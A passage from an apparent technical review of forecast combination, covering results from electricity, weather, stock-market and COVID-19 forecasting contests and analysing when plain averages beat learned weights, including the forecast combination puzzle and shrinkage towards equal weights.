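Ziel's aggregate had an error of 11.89 megawatts in the contest, about 4% better than the best single model. On the 60 days used to select the models, the gain had been about 10%. Some drop is normal, because models chosen for their results on certain data usually perform better on those data than on new data.

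The gap between the two entries probably has more to do with the experts than with the aggregation rules. The winners' best expert had an error of 11.2 and Ziel's had one of roughly 12.4, a slightly larger gap than the one between the two aggregates. Each team's best expert was a linear model. Ziel also tried neural networks and boosted trees, but they forecast poorly and did not improve the combination. In the winning entry, a neural network became competitive once a Kalman filter updated its last layer.

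### What thirty days at one place can establish

The 30 days contain 720 hourly errors, but errors within a day tend to be alike, so they carry much less information than 720 independent ones. Farrokhabadi and colleagues took this into account by resampling the results in blocks of 24 hours. They also ran Diebold–Mariano tests, which check whether the average difference between two forecasts' losses is larger than chance would explain. The winning entry was significantly better than all the others. The tests could not separate second to fifth place, and they disagreed on whether the teams in sixth to ninth place had really beaten the benchmark. (Ziel writes that the organisers found no significant difference among the top three, but their report contradicts this for first place.)

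These tests compare complete entries, so they don't show which component made the winner better. The winners compared settings and experts in replays they ran afterwards, without significance tests. The advantage of adaptation is large enough to be convincing. For the linear model, the daily advantage averaged 11.6 megawatts. If it varied independently from day to day, its standard deviation would have to be above 30 megawatts for chance to be a plausible explanation. The 0.3-megawatt gain from aggregation is much less certain. If that daily difference had a standard deviation of only 2 megawatts, the standard error of its 30-day average would be 0.37 megawatts, which is larger than the gain.

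The contest also did not test how the methods perform at the start of a crisis. By January 2021 the entrants had ten months of pandemic data to learn from, and the load may have become fairly predictable again. The offline autoregressive model and neural network, both adjusted for recent errors, had lower errors in the contest than in January and February 2020, just before the pandemic. The autoregressive model's error was 14.6 megawatts, compared with 27.0 before the pandemic, and the neural network's was 16.7, compared with 20.6.

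Farrokhabadi and colleagues caution that the methods might not work as well elsewhere or after a different kind of shock. They also question whether grid operators would find large pools of models worthwhile, since every model needs staff and computing time and may improve the forecast only marginally. They think the stronger argument for such pools is that they can adapt to sudden changes.

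## What do other competitions in numerical forecasting show?

Entrants can learn weights during a competition only if the organisers release outcomes between submissions, as they did in the IEEE DataPort contest. If entrants submit only once, they can still combine models, but they must fix the weights beforehand. Success in such a contest supports combining forecasts, but it doesn't show whether updating the weights helps.

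| Contest | Task | Scored rounds | Outcomes between rounds? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEFCom2014, load | Hourly load over the next month | 12 | Yes | Pinball loss |
| GEFCom2014, price | Hourly prices for one day | 12 | Yes | Pinball loss |
| Subseasonal Rodeo | Temperature and rainfall 3 to 6 weeks ahead | 26 | Yes, but late | Match with the observed pattern |
| M6 | Relative returns of 100 assets, and a portfolio | 12 | Yes | Ranked probability score, and return divided by risk |
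| M4 | 100,000 series of many kinds | 1 | No | Percentage and scaled errors |
| M5 | Walmart's sales over 28 days | 1 | No | Scaled squared error |

### Electricity load and prices in 2014

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014) had tracks for load, price, wind and solar power. Its organisers, Hong, Pinson and colleagues, report that it attracted 581 participants from 61 countries. Entrants in the load and price tracks submitted 99 quantiles for every hour.

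In the load track, entrants forecast one month at a time. *GEFCom2014 load forecasting data* (2017) describes 15 rounds, the first three for practice. The organisers supplied 69 months of load data and 117 months of temperature data at the start, and added more in every round. In the price track, each round covered the 24 hours of a single day, and entrants also received load forecasts.

Pierre Gaillard, Yannig Goude and Raphaël Nédellec, from the French electricity company EDF, won both tracks. Goude, Nédellec and Hebrail (2015), in *Some Statistical Modeling Problems at EDF*, count 333 teams in the load track and 250 in the price track. Since Gaillard was one of the inventors of ML-Poly and had developed the opera package with Goude and others, it is tempting to count both wins as successes for expert aggregation. But the team's main method was a single type of model, which Gaillard, Goude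 and Nédellec (2015), in *Probabilistic load and price forecasting*, call quantGAM. It has three steps:

1. Fit an additive model to the average load.
2. Fit a second additive model to the squared errors of the first, to estimate how the variance changes.
3. For each of the 99 levels, run a linear quantile regression with the estimated mean and variance as inputs.

Temperature is uncertain a month ahead, so the team built the same kind of model for temperature and fed its distribution into the load model. They used separate short-term models for the first two days. The load win is therefore evidence for the value of a good probabilistic model, but it provides hardly any evidence for the value of online weights.

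Aggregation played a larger part in the price track. Goude and Nédellec (2015), in *Probabilistic Load Forecasts at EDF*, list it as one of three methods the team proposed, alongside quantGAM and a quantile regression with automatic input selection. The pool held thirteen experts: six autoregressive models, two linear regressions, two additive models, two random forests and one set of boosted trees. The team trained the weights on the pinball loss. They also extended the rule from convex to linear combinations, which can produce forecasts outside the experts' range. This is useful at the 1% and 99% levels, where the right forecast may lie outside that range.

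When a team wins using three methods, the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. Other teams didn't need a pool of experts to do well. Weron (2015), in *Advances in probabilistic forecasting*, lists Kolter, Juban and colleagues fourth among the leading price teams. They used one quantile-regression framework for several tracks and also reached the top five for wind and solar power.

### Frozen and updated weights on the same data

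A later replay on the GEFCom2014 data provides more direct evidence. In *Ensemble Methods for Energy Forecasting*, Goude used 50 standard regression and machine-learning models as experts and ran ML-Poly in two ways. The "offline" version learned its weights on data held back from training and then froze them, as an entrant with a single submission must. The "online" version kept updating its weights as outcomes arrived. The table shows how much lower the mean absolute percentage error was than the best single expert's.

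| Data | Frozen weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Daily average load | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| Daily average price | Failed | 1.7% |

For load, about two thirds of the gain came from combining the models, and the rest came from updating the weights. For prices, frozen weights did not work because conditions had changed so much between the training and the test data. Updating the weights made the combination better than the best expert, but only slightly. Goude forecast a single number for each day, so these percentages don't carry over to the competition, where teams forecast hourly quantiles.

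The gain from aggregation also depends on which experts are in the pool. In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating experts*, Gaillard and Goude replayed 244 days of French load with only three experts, built on very different principles: an additive model, a regression between whole daily curves, and a search for similar days in the past. The test left out public holidays and the days next to them. The best expert had a root mean squared error of 744 megawatts, while four aggregation rules had errors between 624 and 638, about 15% lower. Each figure has a margin of error of around ten megawatts. Aggregation gained more with these three dissimilar models than with 50 models on the American load data, but the two tests differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

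### Weather several weeks ahead

The Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo, which the US Bureau of Reclamation ran with the country's weather agency, asked for forecasts of temperature and rainfall in the western United States. In the first contest, from April 2017 to April 2018, entrants submitted forecasts every two weeks. Each submission covered weeks 3–4 and weeks 5–6 ahead, so entrants made two or three more submissions before they learned how accurate the first had been.

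The usual guarantee under such delays comes from running several copies of the aggregation rule in turn. With 26 forecasts a year, three copies would see about nine outcomes each, and four copies six or seven. Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, instead use one set of weights and fill in the missing outcomes with a guess. Their rule DORM ("delayed optimistic regret matching") is a relative of ML-Poly. In each round, the forecaster

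1. adds up the known regret towards each expert;
2. adds a "hint", which is a guess at the regret from the forecasts still waiting for an outcome and from the next one;
3. makes each weight proportional to the positive part of the sum. (With many experts, the rule raises the positive part to a power, but with six this makes no difference.)

In the experiments, the hint was that the missing rounds would look like the latest known one. A good hint lowers the regret, and even with a bad one the regret bound still has the best possible order, $\sqrt{(D+1)T}$ for a delay of $D$ rounds. A variant called DORM+ resets an expert's total to zero whenever it would become negative, so an expert that does badly in spring has no negative total to make up in autumn.

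Flaspohler and colleagues tested the rules on six models from 2011 to 2020, with 26 forecasts a year at 514 locations. This was a replay, so the results are not contest placings. They compared DORM+ with AdaHedgeD, a delayed version of exponential weights that tunes its own learning rate. The average root mean squared errors were:

| Task | DORM+ | AdaHedgeD | Best single model in hindsight | Worst model |
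|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, weeks 3–4 | 21.68 | 21.73 | 21.97 | 23.34 |
| Rainfall, weeks 5–6 | 21.84 | 21.87 | 21.99 | 23.26 |
| Temperature, weeks 3–4 | 2.247 | 2.273 | 2.253 | 2.508 |
| Temperature, weeks 5–6 | 2.303 | 2.316 | 2.270 | 2.569 |

DORM+ had 1.4%, 0.7% and 0.3% less error than the best model on the first three tasks and 1.5% more on the last. These margins are small, but the best model was different for the two rainfall tasks, and picking the worst model would have given an error 6% to 13% above the best model's. As in the electricity contest, the main benefit of aggregation was that the forecaster did not have to know which model to trust.

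The learning rate mattered a lot with so few rounds. A third rule, which set its learning rate from a looser bound, kept its weights almost equal all year and did moderately worse than the best model. AdaHedgeD ended the year with a learning rate nearly 50 times as high and had both the best and the worst years of the three rules. DORM+ fell in between.

One year may be too short for learned weights to settle. Gonzalez, Brayshaw and Ziel (2021), in *A new approach to extended-range multimodel forecasting*, replayed forecasts of European electricity demand and wind power up to five weeks ahead, combining them with BOA and a fixed-rate version of exponential weights. With two forecasts a week, the weights took about two years, or roughly 200 rounds, to settle. Gonzalez and colleagues tuned the rules on those two years and evaluated them only on the following nine. Over those nine years, the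 online rules improved probabilistic skill by 5% to 15% compared with standard ways of combining weather models. In many cases, part of the improvement came from adding simple experts based on the historical climate, which weather services don't usually include in such combinations.

The AI Weather Quest, a live contest that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) started in August 2025, sets a similar problem. Each week, entrants forecast the probability that temperature, pressure and rainfall around the world will fall in each fifth of their usual range, for days 19–25 and days 26–32. A season has 13 rounds. An entrant who starts learning weights in the first round will have seen at most nine outcomes for the shorter horizon and eight for the longer one by the time the last forecast is due. Entrants who want to use learned weights therefore have to learn them mostly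 from earlier years.

### M6: twelve rounds on the stock market

The M competitions are named after Spyros Makridakis, who started them. The sixth ran from March 2022 to February 2023. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, chose 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a stock. Every four weeks, entrants submitted two things for each of these 100 assets:

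- the probabilities that its return over the next four weeks would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on;
- an investment weight, which was negative for a bet against the asset. The absolute weights had to add up to between 25% and 100% of the budget.

The forecasting score was the ranked probability score (RPS), a version of the CRPS for ordered categories:

$$\mathrm{RPS}=\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}(F_k-O_k)^2.$$

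Here $F_k$ is the forecast probability that the asset lands in one of the lowest $k$ fifths, and $O_k$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 20% for each fifth scores 0.24 if the asset ends in the highest or lowest fifth and 0.08 if it ends in the middle one. Its average score over all 100 assets is always 0.16, which was the benchmark. The investment score was a version of the Sharpe ratio, and its benchmark was an equal investment in every asset.

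Of the 163 teams that took part from the first round, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark and only 11 beat both. Teams' forecasting and investment scores were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

Makridakis and colleagues then averaged the submissions of 138 teams, leaving out those that had merely copied the benchmark forecast. The averaged forecast scored below 0.16, beating at least 125 of the 163 teams. Much of this follows from the identity for squared error, which also applies to the RPS and shows that disagreement among forecasts lowers the averaged forecast's score. The average team scored 0.179, so disagreement lowered the score by at least 0.019, far more than the differences among the leading teams.

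Averaging only the best 5%, 10% or 15% of teams gave a better forecast than the winner's. For investments, the average portfolio of the best 5% or 10% did better than the best single team. However, Makridakis and colleagues chose these groups by their final scores, which nobody knew during the contest. They also had to leave out at least the worst fifth of the teams, again chosen in hindsight, for the average portfolio to clearly beat the benchmark. The average of all forecasts is the only result here that a forecaster could have obtained at the time.

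Theory does not guarantee that someone could have learned good weights for the teams during the contest. The constant bound for squared error, $\tfrac12\ln N$, also applies to the RPS, and for 163 teams it is 2.5. Over twelve rounds, that is 0.21 a round, more than the benchmark's entire loss. Many teams also stopped submitting new entries. If a team did not submit, the organisers reused its previous entry, and by the last round only 28% of entries were new. Of the 163 teams, 39 submitted only once, whereas all five forecasting prizewinners updated their entry every round.

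### Too much risk for the accuracy

The investment task also tested how far entrants committed themselves, which is one of the meanings of "risk setting" used here. Makridakis and colleagues modelled each asset's volatility and how the assets move together. For each submission, they then computed the portfolio that would have had the best ratio of return to risk if the submission's forecasts were slightly informative. The table gives medians for each fifth of the submissions, grouped by how well their forecasts turned out. "Risk" is the expected standard deviation of the annual return.

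| Correlation of forecasts with actual returns | Risk, submitted | Risk, recomputed | Ratio, submitted | Ratio, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | 10.8% | 0.8% | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| −0.08 | 11.7% | 0.9% | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| 0.00 | 11.9% | 0.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 11.5% | 0.9% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.22 | 10.3% | 0.9% | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The submitted portfolios had more than ten times the risk of the recomputed ones. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that most participants took far more risk than the accuracy of their forecasts justified. The risk was nearly the same in every row, so teams with poor forecasts took about as much risk as teams with good ones.

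The gap in risk did not by itself lower anyone's rank, because holding half as much of every asset halves both the return and its standard deviation and hardly changes their ratio. The way entrants spread their money across assets did lower the ratio. A portfolio that took account of correlations did better than the one the team had submitted when the forecasts were good, but worse when they were bad, because it followed them more closely.

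Entrants were overconfident in their forecasts too. Even the 38 teams that beat the benchmark gave too much probability to outcomes they rated above 30%, and too little to outcomes they considered very unlikely. Averaging probabilities reduces this overconfidence. Averaging portfolios has a similar effect, because one team's bet on a stock partly cancels another team's bet against it.

### AdaVol: one model that adapts

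One of the leading M6 entries used online learning without combining any experts. *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting* (de Vilmarest and Werge, 2023) describes the entry, which came fifth in forecasting, 42nd in investment decisions and seventh overall. De Vilmarest was also one of the two winners of the post-COVID electricity contest, with an entry that used 72 experts.

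Their starting point was that nobody can reliably predict which asset will do best, but volatile assets are more likely to end up at either extreme. From 2015 to 2020, stocks finished in the highest or lowest fifth 52% of the time and in the middle fifth only 14% of the time. For funds that hold many stocks, the figures were 24% and 28%. In each round, the team

1. estimated the volatility of each asset with AdaVol, a GARCH model that adjusts its parameters a little after every new daily return;
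2. assumed the same average return for all assets of one class, such as stocks or bond funds;
3. simulated the returns of all the assets many times from normal distributions (for one unusual fund, which tracks market volatility, they drew from its past returns instead);
4. searched for the probabilities with the lowest expected RPS over those simulations.

Most of the advantage over the benchmark came from the starting point, without online learning. De Vilmarest and Werge tested simpler versions on the last nine months of 2021. A fixed table of each asset's past frequencies scored 0.1570, compared with 0.16 for the benchmark. Normal distributions with a fixed volatility scored 0.1571, and treating the volatility fund separately lowered this to 0.1567. They point out that the fixed table improved on the benchmark by more than the top teams improved on the fixed table.

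The same volatility forecasts were much less useful for investing. The team came 42nd in investment, only slightly ahead of the benchmark, an equal investment in everything, which would have come 48th. In forecasting, the benchmark would have come 39th. De Vilmarest and Werge note that the investment score depends on correlations between assets and is harder to optimise because it isn't convex. Their approach also deliberately avoided predicting which assets would earn more. The overall ranking averaged the two places, and so few teams did well at both that an average of 23.5 was enough for seventh.

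Like the electricity winners, AdaVol adapted to new data mostly inside the model. But it placed in the top five of 163 teams in M6 as a single model, without the pooling the electricity winners used. That result doesn't show whether AdaVol would have done better as one expert among several.

### M4 and M5: combining without feedback

The 2018 M4 competition required forecasts of 100,000 time series, ranging from yearly to hourly data. The score averaged two measures of error, each relative to a naive forecast. *The M4 Competition* (2020), the organisers' report, classifies 12 of the 17 most accurate methods as combinations, mostly of statistical models.

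The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing and a neural network in a single model, but also averaged several trained copies of it. Montero-Manso and colleagues came second with a weighted average of nine standard methods. Their way of setting the weights needs no feedback over time. They held back the end of each series, forecast it with all nine methods, and trained boosted trees to predict good weights from features of the series, such as the strength of its trend or seasonality. A new series then received the weights that had worked for similar ones. Although each series supplies only one test, the 100,000 series together provided plenty of training data.

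The organisers also entered the plain average of three versions of exponential smoothing as a benchmark. Its percentage error was 12.56, less than 1% lower than the 12.66 of the best of the three. Theta, a single method, did better than this average, with 12.31.

M5, in 2020, was about the daily sales of Walmart products in ten stores, with 42,840 series once totals for stores, departments and states are included. The score gave more weight to products with higher sales. Before the final submission, entrants saw the outcomes for the preceding 28 days, but only one forecast counted. The top three entries all averaged several models:

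- The winners trained 220 sets of boosted trees on different parts of the data and forecast each product in each store with the plain average of six of them. Their error was 22.4% lower than that of the best benchmark.
- The runner-up averaged five versions of a boosted-tree forecast, each adjusted differently to the overall trend.
- The team in third place used the plain average of 43 neural networks.

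The fourth- and fifth-place entries relied on boosted trees without this kind of average. M5 is therefore about as strong evidence for combining forecasts as M4, and its leading teams combined them with equal weights.

Makridakis and colleagues write that the first five M competitions all confirmed the benefits of combining forecasts. Four of them, including M4 and M5, had a single evaluation period and so could not test online weighting. The other, M2, gave entrants new data twice, which is far too few times to learn weights.

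### What the rankings leave out

A count such as 12 out of 17 is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all entrants combined models. If 70% did, and combining made no difference, about 12 of the top 17 would still be combinations. Entrants who build several models may also have more time, more experience and better data than the others, and would probably do well with any one of their models.

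Competition organisers often can't tell which teams combined forecasts. In M6, they sorted entries by the teams' own descriptions, and nearly a quarter of those descriptions were too vague to classify. They also put single time-series models in the same category as combinations of them. They found that four of the nine best forecasting teams used time-series methods, but this doesn't show how many of those four combined models.

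Placings also vary a lot between tasks. *Winners Announced for Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014* (2015) lists a team led by E. S. Mangalova as third for wind, fifth for load and eighth for prices. AdaVol's fifth and 42nd places in the same contest are further apart. A method that wins once may have won because it suited that task.

Detailed accounts of competition entries come mostly from teams that did well. Those of GEFCom2014 and of AdaVol come from teams that finished first and fifth. Stratigakos, whose combination came twelfth in the post-COVID contest and lost to the benchmark, is a rare exception. If a hundred teams try online aggregation and only the five luckiest publish, the published record will look excellent regardless of how well the method works. Goude's slides quote prizewinners from several machine-learning contests, nearly all of whom credit their success to combining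 models. One of them, Alejandro Mosquera, also tried combining models but found that nothing beat a simpler linear model, a result known only because the linear model won a prize.

Organisers are in a better position because they hold every submission, including those of teams that never publish. For each round of M6, they could rank the teams by their scores up to that point, weight them by rank, and compare the result with the plain average of all teams. This would replace a choice made in hindsight with a fair replay of online aggregation, using forecasts the teams made in advance.

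## When does a plain average beat learned weights?

The leading M5 teams gave their models equal weights, and economists have long found such averages hard to beat. In 1969, Bates and Granger derived the best weights for combining two forecasts, but weights estimated from past errors often do no better than a plain average. This is called the *forecast combination puzzle*, a name that goes back to Stock and Watson (2004). *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Lee and Lee, 2025) cites a study of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, in which only a few methods beat the average, and a review of 32 papers, which concluded that complexity usually made forecasts less accurate.

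The best possible weights can't do worse than a plain average, because equal weights are one of the options. When learned weights do worse, the problem must be in finding the best ones.

### The best weight for two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and their covariance is $c$. If the first forecaster gets weight $w$ and the second gets $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

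$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)c.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-c}{D},\qquad D=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2c,$$

where $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Because $V$ is quadratic, the cost of any other weight is

$$V(w)-V(w^*)=D\,(w-w^*)^2.$$

For equal weights, this cost works out as $(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)^2/(4D)$.

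If the standard deviations are 10 and 11 and the correlation is 0.8, then $c=88$, $D=45$ and the best weight is $33/45=0.733$. The error variance is 96.8 with that weight, 99.25 with equal weights and 100 for the better forecaster alone. Knowing the best weight exactly therefore reduces the typical error by only about 1% compared with equal weights, from 9.96 to 9.84. An estimated weight that misses 0.733 by more than 0.233 does worse than equal weights.

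### How far off is an estimated weight?

The weight is usually estimated by least-squares regression on past errors. After $T$ rounds, the estimate's standard error is roughly $\sqrt{V(w^*)/(DT)}$. With 20 rounds the standard error is 0.33, so the estimate misses by more than 0.233 nearly half the time. With 100 rounds it is 0.15, and a miss that large happens about one time in nine. Even the ranking is unreliable after 20 rounds, when the worse forecaster has the better record about a quarter of the time.

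On average, estimating the weight adds about $V(w^*)/T$ to the error variance. This equals the possible gain of 2.45 when $T$ is about 40, so it takes about ten years of quarterly forecasts to break even. More generally, with $m$ forecasters and stable conditions, estimating the weights raises the expected squared error by a fraction $(m-1)/T$ (Elliott and Liao, 2025, *Combining Forecasts*). For seven forecasters and 100 rounds, that is 6%.

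Learning the weights can also bias the combined forecast, even if every individual forecaster is unbiased. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the usual theory leaves this out because it treats the weights as fixed numbers, although they depend on random data.

Estimation error can cancel a gain of 2.5% much more easily than one of 30%, so it explains the puzzle only if the possible gains are usually small.

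### Errors that everyone shares

Elliott and Liao treat each forecast as the best possible forecast plus noise specific to that forecaster, and the outcome as the best possible forecast plus an unforeseeable shock. The shock is part of every forecaster's error, and no choice of weights can reduce that part.

The example above fits this description if the shock has a variance of 88 and the forecasters' own noise has variances of 12 and 33. The best weight then lowers the variance of the combined noise from 11.25 under a plain average to 8.8, a cut of 22%, but total variance, including the shock, falls by only 2.5%. The shock also makes the weight harder to learn from the forecasters' past record.

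High correlation between the forecasts is a poor explanation for the puzzle as long as conditions are stable, though people sometimes blame it because it makes estimated weights erratic. If the correlation in the example is 0.95, the best weights are 1.375 and −0.375, and the standard error of the estimate nearly doubles. The expected loss from estimating the weights is still about $V(w^*)/T$, because a wrong weight matters less when the two forecasts are nearly the same. Meanwhile, the possible gain rises from 2.45 to 9.2.

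Extreme weights rely on the old pattern continuing, so they become dangerous when it changes. The standard protection is to forbid negative weights, as Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) describe in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. This has the same effect as shrinking the estimated covariances. In the example, forbidding negative weights gives weights of 1 and 0, as does lowering the covariance from 104.5 to 100 and the second variance from 121 to 112. Exponential weights, ML-Poly and BOA never use negative weights, so they already have this protection. Much of the evidence for the puzzle comes from regressions that lack it.

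### Small gains even with perfect weights

Elliott and Liao examined how large the gains tend to be, using forecasts of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. They formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 quarters in common. On new data, the plain average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups. The groups overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 6,648 independent groups would. The forecasters had similar error variances, and their errors were positively correlated.

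Elliott and Liao then generated random correlation patterns with these features, keeping only those in which no forecaster's optimal weight was negative. The shock and each forecaster's own noise had equal variances. In the vast majority of cases, perfect weights beat the plain average by less than 5%. With seven forecasters, the loss in accuracy from estimating the weights exceeded that gain in nearly every case after 100 rounds, and in 90% of cases after 200.

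Their simulations with seven forecasters and 100 rounds show that the result depends on those restrictions. The table gives mean squared errors. The last column is for Elliott and Liao's simple rule, which averages whichever subset of forecasters had the lowest past error.

| Pool | Perfect weights | Estimated weights | Plain average | Best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random correlations, no negative best weights | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 |
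| Random correlations, negative best weights possible | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |
| Six uncorrelated forecasters and one redundant one | 1.167 | 1.242 | 1.183 | 1.232 |
| Two uncorrelated forecasters and five near-duplicates | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.715 | 1.528 |

Among cases where all forecasters are equally accurate, the last row is close to the worst for averaging. The five near-duplicates get five sevenths of the weight but add nothing, so it is best to drop them and average the other two.

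All of these pools consist of equally accurate forecasters. That may be a fair assumption for professional economists, but it leaves out the pools where learning weights should help most, such as those with a few good models and many poor ones.

### When the better forecaster changes

If the two forecasters in the first example swap places, the best weight on the first falls from 0.733 to 0.267. Keeping the old weight now gives an error variance of 106.6, compared with 99.25 for equal weights. This loss of 7.35 is three times the earlier gain of 2.45. The ratio is always three to one after such a swap, because the old weight is twice as far from the new optimum as equal weights are, and the excess error variance grows with the square of that distance. A fixed learned weight therefore has to favor the better forecaster more than three quarters of the time to beat equal weights on average.

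Updating the weights shortens the bad spells, but each weight is then estimated from fewer rounds. A weight based on the latest 20 rounds has the standard error of 0.33 calculated above, no matter how many years of data are available.

### Why a regret guarantee does not settle the matter

The equal-weight average is one of the fixed convex combinations of the forecasters, so the best such mixture in hindsight can't have a higher total loss. But learned weights beat the average only if their regret against the best mixture is smaller than the difference in total loss between the average and that mixture.

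In the two-forecaster example, the mixture leads by 2.45 in squared error per round. If forecasts and outcomes span 100 units, that is 0.000245 when they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The regret bound for exponential weights with the gradient trick is about $2.35\sqrt T$ for two experts. The mixture's total lead exceeds that bound only after about 92 million rounds, whereas a regression breaks even after about 40. We therefore can't tell from a worst-case bound which method will win on ordinary data.

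A guarantee against the best single expert helps even less. Here, a method with zero regret towards the better forecaster would have an error variance of 100, which is higher than the plain average's 99.25.

A forecaster who worries that learned weights will do worse than the plain average can add the average to the pool as an expert and give it a large starting weight, as in the section on cautious aggregation.

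### Deaths and cases in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) tested whether weights based on past accuracy improved the combination. The forecasts gave quantiles for each state's cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, and the score was twice the average pinball loss.

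The "trained" versions weighted the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks in proportion to $e^{-\theta s}$, where $s$ is a team's score relative to a naive forecast. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the $\theta$ that would have worked best over the same 12 weeks. This is close to exponential weights with a short memory and a tuned learning rate. The "untrained" versions gave every team equal weight. Both types had a form that used the mean of the teams' quantiles and a form that used the median.

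In the development phase, up to April 2021, training improved the forecasts of both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then kept their methods unchanged and evaluated them from May 2021 to March 2022. Training still helped for deaths, where the weighted median beat the equally weighted one in nearly every week. But it made the case forecasts much worse, with the weighted median scoring on average about 2,400 cases worse than the equally weighted median.

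Ray and colleagues trace the difference to how stable the teams' skill was. Reported cases give early warning of deaths, and a few teams forecast deaths consistently well. Nothing gives similar warning of cases. In July 2021 only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. Within weeks it had the worst, because it kept predicting growth as the wave receded. The trained versions raised its weight just as its forecasts went wrong. Something similar happened with another model in the Omicron wave. Ray and colleagues also computed the best weights for each week in hindsight, and one week's weights only weakly predicted the next week's.

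This is strong evidence because the methods were fixed in advance. A replay that ended in April 2021 would have favoured training for both targets. But the result for cases depends heavily on two waves that hit most states at about the same time, so it is based on far fewer independent events than forecasts. Ray and colleagues also did not test the more elaborate online rules, which they thought would need more data.

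The untrained method that did well was the median. The equally weighted mean usually scored about the same but occasionally failed badly, because some teams submitted wildly wrong forecasts after software errors or data glitches. The Hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, and to trained weights for its death forecasts in November 2021. From January 2022 it also limited the weight of any single model.

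### Two comparisons that learned weights won

In *From Many Models, One*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026) forecast US economic growth one quarter ahead, over 48 quarters, with pools of 1,000 small neural networks. Most of each network's connections are random and stay untrained, so each random draw produces a new expert. They built 16 pools by combining four types of network with four ways of varying the settings.

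AdaHedge, a self-tuning version of exponential weights, had a squared error 19% to 42% lower than the plain average's in all 16 pools. "Follow the leader", which puts all the weight on the expert with the lowest total loss so far, beat the plain average in 14 pools and lost to it in two. The table shows squared errors for one type of network, relative to always forecasting the historical mean.

| What varies within the pool | Plain average | AdaHedge | Follow the leader |
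|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections only | 0.730 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Also memory and training penalty | 0.832 | 0.484 | 0.465 |

Widening the pool made the plain average less accurate and the learned weights more accurate. About a fifth of the networks in the wider pool had such a strong penalty that their forecasts were always close to zero. Learned weights soon drop such networks, while a plain average keeps them. A person would probably have removed them immediately, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of learned weights. With only 48 quarters, a single recession could also account for much of the squared error.

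Ballarin and colleagues prove a regret bound for follow the leader that does not grow with time, but the bound is too loose to explain this success. It is $2+(2\ln K+4)/\Delta^2$ for $K$ experts with independent losses between 0 and 1, where $\Delta$ is the gap in expected loss between the best expert and the runner-up. For 1,000 experts and a gap of 0.1, the bound is nearly 1,800, while the total loss over 48 rounds can be at most 48. The gap among 1,000 similar networks is likely to be much smaller than 0.1, which would make the bound even larger.

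In the other comparison, *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues forecast the date of the first hard freeze of autumn at 103 places in Norway and nearby. They combined a seasonal forecast from 1 September with one from 30 September that reached only to mid-November. For each year from 1999 to 2018, they learned the weights from the other 19 years, including later ones, so this was not an online test. The scores are equivalent to the CRPS. Cunen and colleagues first adjusted the "corrected" forecasts to match the local climate.

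| Method | Corrected forecasts | Raw forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal forecast alone | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
| Equal weights | 0.0747 | 0.0918 |
| One learned weight | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Gaussian pool, three learned parameters | 0.0762 | 0.0772 |
| Beta pool, three learned parameters | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |

With corrected forecasts, one learned weight beat equal weights by 3%, and equal weights beat both three-parameter methods. Nineteen years of data were enough to learn one parameter per place, but not three. With raw forecasts, the extra parameters helped because they corrected large biases that no weighting could remove.

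The differences in skill also had a lasting physical cause. Frost comes late on the coast, often after the shorter forecast has ended, so the learned weights there were higher for the seasonal forecast. They were higher for the shorter one inland and in the far north, where frost comes early. Cunen and colleagues also simulated a case where one source was much better than the other. With 20 years of training data, every combination did worse than the better source alone, but with 1,000 years, most beat it.

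### Shrinking towards equality

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between equal and fully learned weights. Writing each of $N$ weights as

$$w_i=\frac1N+\delta_i$$

and penalising large values of $\delta_i$ pulls the weights towards equality unless the data speak clearly against it. Diebold and Shin called one such method the "egalitarian lasso" in 2019.

Lee and Lee tested this idea on five monthly US series, including inflation and unemployment, forecasting one to three months ahead. They built 119 simple forecasts, each from a single economic indicator, and learned the weights from 480 months of data. Weights learned by ordinary least squares gave 1.14 to 2.06 times the squared error of the plain average. By the formula $(m-1)/T$, the increase would be only about 25% if the relationships were stable, so estimation error alone probably doesn't explain the result. The relationships between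 the indicators and the economy may have changed over those 40 years.

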